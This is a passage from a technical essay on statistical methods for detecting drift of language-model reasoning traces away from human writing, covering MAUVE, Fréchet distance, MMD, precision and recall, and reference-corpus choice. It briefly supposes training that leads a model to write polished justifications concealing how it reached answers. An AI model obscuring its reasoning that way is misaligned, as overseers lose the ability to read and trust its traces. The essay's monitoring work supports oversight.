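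A reasonable compromise is to fit one set of clusters on the human texts and an equal number of traces from every checkpoint so far. Late changes can then form their own clusters, and all the scores still use the same set. When a new checkpoint arrives, the overseer would have to refit the clusters and rescore the whole series, so earlier scores may change slightly.

The extra work is modest. Computing the vectors is the slowest step, at about ten minutes for 5,000 texts on one graphics processor according to the software guide, but the overseer can store them for reuse. Clustering 5,000 to 10,000 texts takes a few minutes, though pooling many checkpoints would take longer. The function described in *Detailed API* doesn't accept existing clusters, so the overseer would need separate code to count the texts in each cluster and compute the divergences.

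With fixed clusters, it also makes sense to record how far each trace lies from its nearest cluster center. If these distances grow while the histogram stays the same, the traces are changing in a way the clusters don't capture, and the clusters need to be refit.

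## Fréchet and kernel distances between embeddings

MAUVE can miss a slight change that affects every trace, because most vectors stay in the same cluster. The Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy use the vectors without clustering them. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the two collections of vectors, while maximum mean discrepancy compares individual vectors in pairs.

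### The Fréchet formula

The squared Fréchet distance between two sets of vectors is

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean vectors, and the first term is the squared straight-line distance between them. It grows when the average reasoning trace moves away from the average human text. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Tr, the matrix trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term is zero when the covariances match and grows the more they differ. If both sets follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, d² is also the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to form the other.

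In one dimension the formula reduces to

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. With means of 0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, d² is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

A fair coin that gives −1 or +1 and a standard normal distribution both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so d² between them is 0. But the coin gives only two values, and the normal distribution almost never produces either of them exactly. Similarly, if people reasoned in two distinct styles and a model wrote a range of blends between them, the means and covariances of their embeddings could match even though few of the model's traces resembled anything a person wrote.

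### From images to text

Heusel and colleagues introduced the measure in 2017 for generated images, using vectors from the image classifier Inception. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) was apparently the first paper to apply it to text. It compared 10,000 generated sentences with 10,000 real ones, using the sentence-embedding model InferSent.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, then tested what the distance detects. It rose sharply as they removed topics from a sample of real sentences, and three embedding models gave similar results. It also rose when they deleted many words at random, but changed little when they swapped words around. They attributed this to InferSent, which keeps only the largest value in each dimension across a sentence and so may discard information about word order.

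They also trained three small language models of different sizes and measured the distance during training. The distance generally ranked both the models and each model's checkpoints in the right order. This is the closest of these early tests to monitoring drift. But the models were learning to write single sentences from scratch, so their text probably changed far more between checkpoints than a reasoning model's does.

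Later papers changed the embedding and sometimes the formula. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found the distance useful for choosing models but sensitive to sentence length. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) used vectors from BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and reported d instead of d². That change in formula alone would raise the score in the example above from 0.29 to 0.54, so values from different papers are not comparable.

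*Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared chatbot exchanges with real ones in six collections of dialogue. When computed from RoBERTa vectors, the distance ranked the chatbots much as human raters did, with correlations between 0.80 and 1.00. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 with BERT vectors. One of the two perfect correlations for RoBERTa came from a collection with only four systems, where a random order would match the human ranking one time in 24.

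Xiang and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa did better because its vectors are closer to Gaussian. A test of each dimension supported this slightly, but the results varied widely between dimensions, and a set of vectors can look Gaussian in every dimension without being Gaussian overall. On one collection with separate ratings for relevance and grammar, the distance with RoBERTa vectors had a correlation of 0.976 with relevance but only 0.429 with grammar, which was still the best grammar result of any measure they tried. The weak correlation with grammar is discouraging for trace monitoring, since most reported changes in reasoning text affect wording and form.

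### Longer text looks more human

Pillutla and colleagues compared GPT-2 continuations of different maximum lengths with human text. MAUVE correctly placed the longer continuations further from human text, whereas the Fréchet distance incorrectly placed them closer.

Even so, the Fréchet distance ranked GPT-2's model sizes and decoding methods almost exactly as MAUVE did, with a correlation of 0.997. Its worst-case correlation with the human-likeness ratings was the same as MAUVE's, at 0.857. These settings all had the same maximum length, so their ranking couldn't reveal the problem.

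The Gaussian assumption probably didn't cause the error. Pillutla and colleagues also computed the transport cost directly from the vectors, without assuming a shape for the distribution, and got the same wrong trend. A version of MAUVE that did assume Gaussians gave the correct trend after they reduced the vectors to a few dimensions. Clustering the vectors before computing the transport cost also corrected the trend. They suggest that clustering makes the estimate more stable, but they don't settle on an explanation.

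Scale may be part of the explanation. Halving every number in the first one-dimensional example lowers d² from 0.29 to about 0.07, but the two distributions are exactly as easy to tell apart as before, and the KL divergence doesn't change. So if the vectors of longer texts lie closer together, the Fréchet distance will shrink for that reason alone. Scale is at best a partial explanation, because transport costs between clusters also depend on it.

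In a training run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, where responses grew longer, a Fréchet distance might therefore decrease even as the wording moves away from human writing, unless the overseer matches text lengths.

### Why the covariance needs so many texts

A covariance matrix for 1,000-dimensional vectors has 500,500 distinct entries. A thousand texts supply a million numbers, or about two per entry, so the estimate is very noisy. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated matrix also shows no variation in some directions. Xiang and colleagues had 60 to 150 samples per collection. Standard BERT and RoBERTa vectors have 768 dimensions, but 60 samples can vary in at most 59 directions.

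This noise nearly always makes the distance too large. Suppose both collections come from the same source, and each of 1,000 dimensions varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The true distance is 0. With n texts on each side, errors in the means add about 2,000/n to d², and errors in the covariances add about 500,000/n:

| Texts per side | Added by the means | Added by the covariances |
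|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 10 |

For comparison, a real shift of half a standard deviation in every dimension would add 250. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions, so the bias is smaller than in the table, but it is still a serious problem in practice. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports strong bias with up to 10,000 images and shows that no unbiased estimator of the Fréchet distance exists.

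Using the same number of texts for every checkpoint doesn't solve the bias problem. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the bias is roughly K/N, where N is the number of generated samples and K depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with identical designs, and which one scored better depended on N. In a training run, K could change from one checkpoint to the next. If the traces became less varied, the bias would shrink, which could hide part of a real move away from human text.

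They correct for this by extrapolating. They generate 50,000 images, compute the distance at 15 sample sizes from 5,000 upward, and fit a straight line to the distances against 1/N. The line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the distance for an unlimited sample. When they used such a line to predict the distance for 100,000 images, the prediction was very close to the true value.

The method would take a lot of compute for long reasoning traces. It also corrects only for the number of generated samples, because Chong and Forsyth keep the real images fixed. If the reference corpus is human reasoning, it is likely to be smaller than the set of model traces, and extrapolating over the number of traces won't correct the errors in the corpus's covariance.

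### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids estimating a covariance matrix. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two vectors are. If x and x′ are the vectors of two human texts and y and y′ those of two traces, all drawn independently, then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E denotes an average. The formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both collections come from the same source, the three averages are equal and MMD² is 0.

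The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width h. Despite its name, it doesn't assume that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. For the coin and the normal distribution, with h = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within the coin's values, 0.577 within the normal's and 0.551 between the two. MMD² is about 0.044, so it detects the difference between the two distributions, while the Fréchet distance between them is 0.

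With n human texts and m traces, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimator as

Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n(n − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / m(m − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / nm

The first two sums leave out pairs in which i = j, because a text's similarity to itself is always 1 and including those pairs would inflate the result. The estimate is right on average for any sample size, and it can fall slightly below zero when the collections match. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, a kernel estimate from 2,000 images was essentially 0, while the Fréchet estimate was still quite large.

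#### Choosing the kernel

MMD depends on the kernel as well as on the embedding. If the kernel width h is 10 instead of 1, MMD² for the coin and the normal distribution drops below 0.00000001, because the kernel is close to 1 for nearly every pair of values. If h is far too small, the kernel is close to zero for every pair of different texts, and so are all three averages. A common rule sets h to the median distance between pairs of vectors.

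*Demystifying MMD GANs* uses a cubic kernel, (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of dimensions, so there is no width to choose. But this kernel compares only averages of products of up to three coordinates. The coin and the normal distribution agree on all of those, so the MMD between them would be 0, as the Fréchet distance is. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only when the distributions are the same. With the simplest kernel, x·y, MMD² is the squared distance between the means, which is the first term of the Fréchet formula.

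#### Testing for a difference

Shuffling the labels gives a null comparison for MMD, as it does for MAUVE. *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025) uses this as a significance test, with perhaps 1,000 shuffles. The observed value is significant if very few shuffles produce a value at least as large. The test takes little compute for MMD because the similarities between texts are computed only once. With the Fréchet distance, each shuffle requires a new matrix square root, which *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) identifies as the main bottleneck.

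### Recent uses on language-model text

*MMD-Flagger* (2025) uses MMD to compare sets of answers to a single prompt and detect hallucinations. *CondRelBench* (2026) uses it to compare embeddings of medical text from PubMed, posts from Reddit and synthetic text, since two sources can lie at similar distances from their own centers and still differ in shape or density. All three pairs differed significantly, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.002997. This is the lowest value that 1,000 shuffles can give after a correction for three tests, and it occurs when no shuffle reaches the observed difference. It is evidence that the sources differ but doesn't measure by how much. Traces from every checkpoint might well differ significantly from human text, so an overseer would need to track the size of MMD² as well as the p-value.

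Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, replaced the embedding with counts of 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and nouns formed from verbs. They compared seven models with people on five kinds of writing, from conversation to academic papers, using 600 texts of about 400 tokens on each side. Two human samples almost never differed by more than about 0.0025, and every model differed from the human text by more than that. The models' ranking by distance from human text changed with the kind of writing.

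Nieth and colleagues made two choices that would suit a drift monitor. They set the kernel width from human texts alone and keep it fixed, so all the distances for one kind of writing are comparable. They also use features with plain meanings, which lets them identify what has changed, such as models generally writing longer words than people did. They suggest using the measure to track a model's departure from human language during training, though they tested only finished models.

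*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) reports MMD, Fréchet distance and MAUVE for the same models. Rosmine, a pseudonymous author, trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on web articles with either standard fine-tuning or a new method, and compared their output with 2,000 held-out human texts. For standard fine-tuning, the table gives the best value of each measure across all the settings Rosmine tried.

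| Model size and training | MAUVE | Fréchet | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, standard | 0.997 | 235 | 0.047 |
| 4 billion parameters, new | 0.996 | 182 | 0.025 |
| 8 billion parameters, standard | 0.996 | 223 | 0.041 |
| 8 billion parameters, new | 0.997 | 176 | 0.023 |
| 14 billion parameters, standard | 0.997 | 201 | 0.037 |
| 14 billion parameters, new | 0.997 | 164 | 0.018 |

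MMD and the Fréchet distance both improve with model size and with the new training, while MAUVE barely changes. A language model judging writing quality also preferred the larger models and the new training. However, the comparison may be unfair to MAUVE. At the default settings, two samples of the same writing would score about 0.965, so a score of 0.997 suggests that Rosmine used far fewer clusters or that most texts fell into a few of them, either of which would make MAUVE insensitive.

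A large part of each Fréchet value could be bias, because the embedding has thousands of dimensions and the values were computed from 2,000 texts. Rosmine offers the new training method as a service and keeps it secret, so outsiders can't check whether it directly optimizes something close to MMD.

### Which distance suits small shifts

Suppose again that 1,000 dimensions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that an overseer has 5,000 texts on each side. Training moves the average trace by a tenth of a standard deviation in 100 of the dimensions. The squared Fréchet distance rises by 1, about five times its noise of roughly 0.2 between samples. With h set to the typical distance between texts, MMD² rises by only 0.0003, but this is more than 50 times its noise of about 0.000005. The squared Fréchet distance also has a bias of about 100, so a 1 percent change in that bias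 would look as large as the shift.

MMD loses this advantage when the mean embedding stays the same and only the spread changes. If the variance in those 100 dimensions rises by 20 percent, the squared Fréchet distance increases by about 0.9 and MMD² by about 0.000015, each only a few times the noise. In high dimensions, a Gaussian kernel of this width responds mostly to differences between means, and a narrower one would add noise.

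Evidence from images also favors MMD for detecting gradual change. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, cites work in which the Fréchet distance did not reflect gradual improvements in quality and sometimes improved when researchers distorted the images, while MMD behaved consistently. But that version of MMD also used vectors from CLIP, a newer model than Inception, so the better embedding may explain part of the difference.

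MMD with the unbiased estimator and a fixed kernel width is therefore the better choice for detecting a slight change that affects most traces. It still needs to be tested on texts of different lengths, because with a fixed width it also shrinks when the vectors move closer together, which could reproduce the Fréchet distance's mistake.

MMD is less suited to detecting a severe change in a few traces. If a small share of traces turns into gibberish and the rest match human text, MMD² grows with the square of that share. At 10 percent it is a hundredth of its value when every trace is gibberish, and at 1 percent it is a ten-thousandth. The frontier integral would be more sensitive here if the gibberish forms its own clusters, because it then grows in proportion to the share.

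## Precision and recall for text distributions

MAUVE, the Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) each combine two errors in one number. A model can write text that people wouldn't, and it can fail to cover the range of text that people write. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of model texts that fall within the region of human texts, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the region of model texts.

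In reasoning traces, a fall in precision would suggest that the model had started producing strange new text, which is the more urgent problem for an overseer. Lower recall would suggest that it had narrowed to a few templates, perhaps restating the problem the same way at the start of every trace and ending with the same check.

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) shows how a single score can hide the difference between low precision and low recall. The reference set contained news articles about world affairs and sport. One test collection contained only world affairs, and another contained equal amounts of world affairs, sport, business and technology. MAUVE scored the two collections almost identically. Precision and recall separated them because the first lacked sport and the second added business and technology.

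### Regions built from nearest neighbors

Sajjadi and colleagues introduced precision and recall for generated images in 2018, using clusters. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that the clusters gave misleading results when a model packed many similar images into a small part of the embedding space. They used nearest neighbors instead. Applied to text, their method has four steps:

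1. Embed equal numbers of human and model texts.
2. Around each human vector, draw a sphere that just reaches its kth nearest human neighbor. All these spheres together form the human region.
3. Build the model region from the model vectors in the same way.
4. Count the share of model vectors inside the human region, which is precision, and the share of human vectors inside the model region, which is recall.

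The spheres are small where texts lie close together and large where texts are sparse. A larger k makes every sphere bigger, which raises both precision and recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

A single outlier can greatly enlarge the region this method counts as human-like. For example, if human texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and k = 1, the first three each have a neighbor 1 unit away, so their spheres have radius 1. The nearest neighbor of the outlier at 10 is at 2, so its radius is 8 and its sphere runs from 2 to 18. Model texts at 5 and 17 therefore count as human-like, though without the outlier the human region would end at 3.

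Outliers among the model's texts inflate recall in the same way. Suppose the model's texts lie at −20, 5, 6 and 7. The sphere around the text at −20 has a radius of 25, so it covers the human texts at 0, 1 and 2. Precision and recall are both 0.75, although every model text is at least 3 units from the nearest human text. In practice, a few garbled documents in the reference corpus could make garbled traces look human, and a few broken traces could make a model look more varied than it is.

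### Density and coverage

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh et al., 2020) proposes replacing precision with density and recall with coverage. Both use only the spheres around human texts. Density is the number of these spheres that contain a given model text, averaged over all model texts and divided by k. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one model text.

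Density reduces the outlier's influence without removing it. With k = 1, the model text at 5 lies in one human sphere and has a density of 1, while a text at 1.5 lies in two and has a density of 2. With k = 2, the density at 5 drops to 0.5 and the density at 1.5 stays at 2. Coverage reduces the outlier's influence more, because the text at 5 lies only in the outlier's sphere, which gives a coverage of 1/4. The table compares all four measures for k = 1.

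| Model texts | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| −20, 5, 6, 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The last row follows a construction from *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020). If a model produces only two texts, copied from opposite ends of the human collection, the sphere around each one reaches the other and covers everything between them, so precision and recall are both perfect. Coverage is high here only because there are so few human texts. With 5,000 human texts and k = 5, two model texts would typically fall in about ten human spheres, for a coverage of 0.002.

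Density and coverage also have known values when both collections come from the same source. The expected density is exactly 1. For coverage, consider one human text and its k nearest neighbors in the two collections combined. If the collections are the same size, each neighbor is about equally likely to be human or model text. The sphere is empty of model text only if all k neighbors are human, so the expected coverage is about

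1 − 1/2^k

For k = 5, this is 0.969. Precision and recall have no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues drew both collections from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, precision was only 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97.

The formula assumes independent samples of equal size. With 5,000 human texts and 1,250 traces, four in five neighbors would be human texts, and coverage would be about 0.67 even for a perfect model. Coverage would be little higher with 5,000 traces if they were four near-identical attempts at each of 1,250 problems. An overseer who changed the number of attempts per problem partway through training could mistake the resulting change in coverage for narrowing.

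Another test by Naeem and colleagues resembles what reinforcement learning might do to traces. The human data formed ten groups, and the researchers gradually moved the model's texts out of nine groups at once and into the tenth. Recall barely changed until the tenth group held 90 percent of the model's texts, whereas coverage fell steadily. Recall stays high because the few texts left in a shrinking group have distant neighbors, so their spheres are large and still cover the human texts there. A model that still used its old styles occasionally would therefore keep a high recall long after it had settled on one template.

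### The reversed trends on GPT-2 text

Pillutla and colleagues also tested precision and recall on GPT-2's continuations of web articles. Recall rose with model size, as expected, but precision fell, which would mean that the smallest GPT-2 writes the most human-like text. Precision rose as the continuations became longer, although GPT-2's text gets worse with length.

The results for decoding were reversed too. Precision was highest with a nucleus-sampling threshold of 1, where the model can pick any token, and recall was highest at 0.9. The researchers had expected precision to be highest between 0.9 and 0.95 and recall to be highest at 1. They found the same trends for values of k from 1 to 25.

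*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) gives a possible explanation. Suppose the human vectors lie on the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in a space with many dimensions. Two random points on that surface are almost always about √2 apart, so the sphere around each human text has a radius of about √2. A model text at distance r from the center is about √(1 + r²) from every human text, so it falls inside the human texts' spheres if r is less than 1 and outside them if r is greater than 1. Precision is therefore close to 1 for a model whose texts are all at the center, where there are no human texts, and close to 0 for one whose texts are slightly outside the surface.

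Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved this for spheres and observed a similar effect in photographs. Copies with 40 percent of the normal contrast had higher precision than the unaltered photographs. Recall has the opposite bias, so it falls when the model's vectors contract toward the center and rises when they spread outward.

This would explain two of the GPT-2 trends. If larger models write more varied text, the vectors of their texts spread out, which raises recall and lowers precision. If the vectors of longer texts lie closer together, as the Fréchet distance's error with text length also suggests, precision rises with length. But it doesn't fit the decoding results, because a threshold of 1 should give the most varied text and so the lowest precision. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on text.

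Coverage doesn't solve this problem because it has the opposite bias to recall and stays high when the model's vectors contract. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed suggest reporting the lower of recall and coverage, and they pair precision with a similar counterpart. This makes the measures more symmetric, but the lower value still fails when recall and coverage fail in the same way.

The length result is the most serious for monitoring because, if traces grow longer during a run, precision could rise even as the writing becomes stranger.

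### Larger language models

Le Bronnec and colleagues applied the same definitions to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia. They compared 4,000 texts per side, because the values levelled off at about 3,000, and set k = 4. They used GPT-2 Large embeddings, compressed to keep 90 percent of the variation. The tasks included continuing a web article from its first ten words and writing Wikipedia-style biographies.

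Instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than the pre-trained models they were built from. On the web articles, MAUVE showed no clear difference between the two types. Larger models had higher recall, which agrees with the GPT-2 test. In the biography task, adding example biographies to the prompt raised precision for all models and recall for the instruction-tuned ones, up to a plateau. Part of the instruction-tuned models' lower recall therefore depended on the prompt.

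These results are sensible, but they don't overturn the GPT-2 results. Le Bronnec and colleagues didn't test whether precision falls as text gets worse with length, which is where it failed before. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed would also predict higher precision and lower recall if instruction tuning only made the vectors contract, without making any single text more human-like.

Independent ratings could settle this, but the available ones are weak. GPT-3.5-turbo replaced human raters, and its quality scores for biographies rose with precision among the pre-trained models. The researchers excluded the instruction-tuned models from that comparison because GPT-3.5-turbo gave all of them high scores. The metrics also depend on the embedding, since scores from GPT-2 Large and RoBERTa correlated at 0.85 for precision but only 0.67 for recall. All the texts were in English and no longer than about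 450 tokens, so the study offers little direct evidence about reasoning traces.

### Narrowing after reinforcement learning

Other measures give more direct evidence that reinforcement learning narrows traces. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) collected 256 traces per problem for a set of competition mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped traces that shared many short sequences of characters and counted the groups. Models trained with reinforcement learning produced fewer distinct correct traces, and fewer distinct incorrect ones, than the models they started from.

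The drop in incorrect traces is partly due to higher accuracy, which leaves fewer wrong traces to group. The drop in correct traces is better evidence of narrowing, because it happened even though their share rose. Matsutani and colleagues also sorted individual sentences into 2,000 clusters and found that reinforcement learning concentrated the reasoning in fewer kinds of steps. Frequency fell about 2.5 times as steeply from the most used cluster to the least used as it did before reinforcement learning. They compared finished models, so their results don't show when the narrowing happened.

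Correct approaches can disappear during training even though the reward doesn't favor one over another. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, attribute the loss to chance. Training reinforces only the responses that the model happens to sample. If the model happens to sample one approach more often early on, that approach becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again.

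Li and colleagues simulated 900 runs with two equally rewarded approaches. They called an approach under-sampled when its expected count in a group of responses was below one. In 92.4 percent of the runs, an approach became under-sampled within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6 percent of those runs recovered over the next 200 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 responses per question, so any approach with a probability below 1 in 16 was under-sampled by this definition. The KL penalty in that training run may have done little to bring lost approaches back, because DeepSeek-AI kept updating the reference model.

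In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) focus on problems that the model can already solve. More training on these problems adds no new ability but still shifts probability toward the traces the model already prefers. This helps explain why training can improve accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

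Fine-tuning may reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and measured the distances between the embeddings of 16 responses to the same prompt. Fine-tuning on traces written by two other models removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 percent of it.

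For the fine-tuned reasoning model, a later stage of reinforcement learning raised this embedding-based diversity slightly, but word-level variety fell on nearly all tasks. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues removed that model's traces before measuring, so its figures describe only final answers. This could also explain why they found that fine-tuning reduced variety while Matsutani and colleagues found that it added distinct correct traces.

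All of these studies compare several responses to one problem, whereas recall and coverage usually pool responses to many problems. Pooling could hide narrowing. If a model solved each of 5,000 problems in a single fixed way, its traces would still span 5,000 subjects and cover much of the region occupied by human text. An overseer could detect narrowing better by sampling several traces per problem and tracking the average distance between them. This method needs no human text, and adding a string-based distance to the embedding distance would catch a loss of variety in wording.

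### Using precision and recall to diagnose drift

Precision and recall are too easily distorted to be the main test for drift, but they can help explain a change that another measure has detected.

Precision and recall detect slight changes poorly because they only count whether each point falls inside a sphere. If every trace becomes a little terser, most will stay inside the human spheres and precision will barely move. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data, including precision and recall and density and coverage. All of them failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, and a new habit of wording might affect only a few dimensions of an embedding. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes modified versions of density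 and coverage and tests them on the same artificial checks, but those results don't show how well they work on text.

Precision is better suited to detecting severe changes in a small share of traces. If 1 percent of traces turn into gibberish, precision falls by at most 0.01. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that precision had a standard deviation of 0.005 between batches from the same model, so the difference between two batches would have a standard deviation of about 0.007. A drop of 0.01 would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, but the change would be clearly detectable if 5 percent of traces turned into gibberish, provided the gibberish fell outside the region covered by the human texts. Resampling the human texts produced a larger standard deviation, 0.024, so every checkpoint has to be compared with the same human texts.

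If MAUVE or MMD has already changed, a clear fall in precision, with text lengths matched, would suggest that the model is producing new kinds of text, and a fall in coverage would suggest that its range of text has narrowed. A rise in precision doesn't rule out drift, because it can happen when the embedding vectors contract.

The overseer can also use an early checkpoint as the reference instead of human text. Le Bronnec and colleagues similarly used one model as the reference for another on creative writing. Measured against Llama 2 70B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, so it wrote almost nothing outside the larger model's range but didn't cover all of it. For two checkpoints given the same problems, low precision would mean the later one writes text unlike anything in the earlier sample.

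Computing precision also classifies each trace as inside or outside the reference region, which a single distance between collections does not. Reviewers can read the outside traces first to see whether they contain gibberish, a new notation or just an unusual problem.

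## Choosing the human reference and reading the distance from it

All these distances depend on a reference corpus, and reasoning traces have no obvious one. Unlike the GPT-2 texts that Pillutla and colleagues tested, a 10,000-token trace has no human counterpart, because people rarely write down their reasoning at length as they work through a problem.

Even when people describe their reasoning, they usually do it afterwards. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former mathematics competitors to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. The solutions still tended to give conclusions before the steps that supported them. For example, a person would often start by saying that a triangle is equilateral, while a model might first find that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, and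 only then reach that conclusion. The first set of human solutions averaged 2,679 tokens, about 8 percent of the longest response that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write early in its training.

### Candidates for a reference corpus

Transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solve problems are probably the closest human equivalent to model reasoning text. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts from 236 people on 30 problems that they also gave to language models. The median transcript has only 326 words. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and published 4,947 usable transcripts.

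Speech is an incomplete record of thought. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task, although a program had reminded participants to keep talking. The speech-recognition model sometimes turned silence into phrases such as "Thank you", so unchecked transcripts could introduce machine errors into the human reference. Thinking aloud also increased the time per problem from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds, though it didn't noticeably change which problems people found hard.

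A trace can also be far from think-aloud speech because it is easier to follow. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) took 630 remarks by ten chemistry students and asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and produce each student's next remark. The generated remarks were longer, more coherent and less varied than the real ones. After a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 reconstructed the whole problem and solved it in several steps. The average cosine similarity between the real and generated remarks was 0.16. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model and was told to play a role, but the result shows that text can be far from this kind of reference because it is more polished.

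Worked solutions have the opposite problem. MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, comes with human solutions that Roytburg and colleagues describe as terse. A trace that tries several approaches would start out far from these solutions. If training taught the model to settle on an answer first and then write a neat justification, its traces could move closer to the reference while revealing less about how it reached the answer.

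The solutions that Du and colleagues collected fall between speech and a finished proof. They published four versions, and the first is the best reference because they had told the volunteers not to copy the style of reasoning models. The second added headings such as "But wait...", and the fourth put the steps in order of discovery to mirror how models reason. Distance from the later versions would partly measure distance from human imitations of model reasoning. The collection is also small, and the first version would supply only about 250 chunks of 512 tokens.

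Forum threads contain wrong turns and corrections, but they are conversations between several people, and many posters write only after they have solved the problem. Drafts and scratch paper are closest in purpose to reasoning traces. However, they rely on diagrams and crossings-out, and no large public collection seems to exist. General web text is plentiful, but most of it covers other subjects, so differences in subject and genre would account for most of the distance.

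| Reference | What distance from it would mostly reflect | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud transcripts | Polish, and the difference between speech and writing | 1,346 transcripts from Li and colleagues; 4,947 from Wurgaft and colleagues; 630 remarks used by Borchers and colleagues |
| Reasoning written out in detail | Differences in style and in the order of steps | 50 problems in four versions from Du and colleagues |
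| Worked solutions | How much the model explores and checks | MATH and similar collections |
| Forum threads | The lack of conversation in traces | Public forums, after cleaning |
| Drafts and scratch work | Differences between two kinds of private working | No large collection |
| General web text | Subject and genre | Abundant |

Large collections of reasoning data are usually unsuitable as the human reference. Du and colleagues describe one with 3.2 million long solutions to 540,000 problems, but models wrote the solutions. Recent forum posts may also contain model-written text, so older ones are safer.

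An overseer would learn more from two human references, think-aloud speech and worked solutions, than from one. If traces move away from think-aloud speech and towards worked solutions, they are probably becoming more polished. If they move away from both, polish is a less likely explanation, and someone should read a sample of the traces.

### Topic, length and formatting

The best way to control for topic is to have people and the model work on the same problems in the same proportions. The data from Li and colleagues and from Du and colleagues allow this, as do collections of worked solutions. An overseer could also match forum threads by giving the model the problems people discuss in them, but general web text can't be matched this way.

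Length needs its own control. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* compares two versions of a decoding method after cutting the texts to different lengths. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024) reports these MAUVE scores for Wikipedia-style text:

| Tokens kept | Standard version | Adaptive version | Standard texts long enough to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 1,296 |
| 128 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 1,250 |
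| 160 | 0.697 | 0.805 | 845 |
| 192 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 529 |

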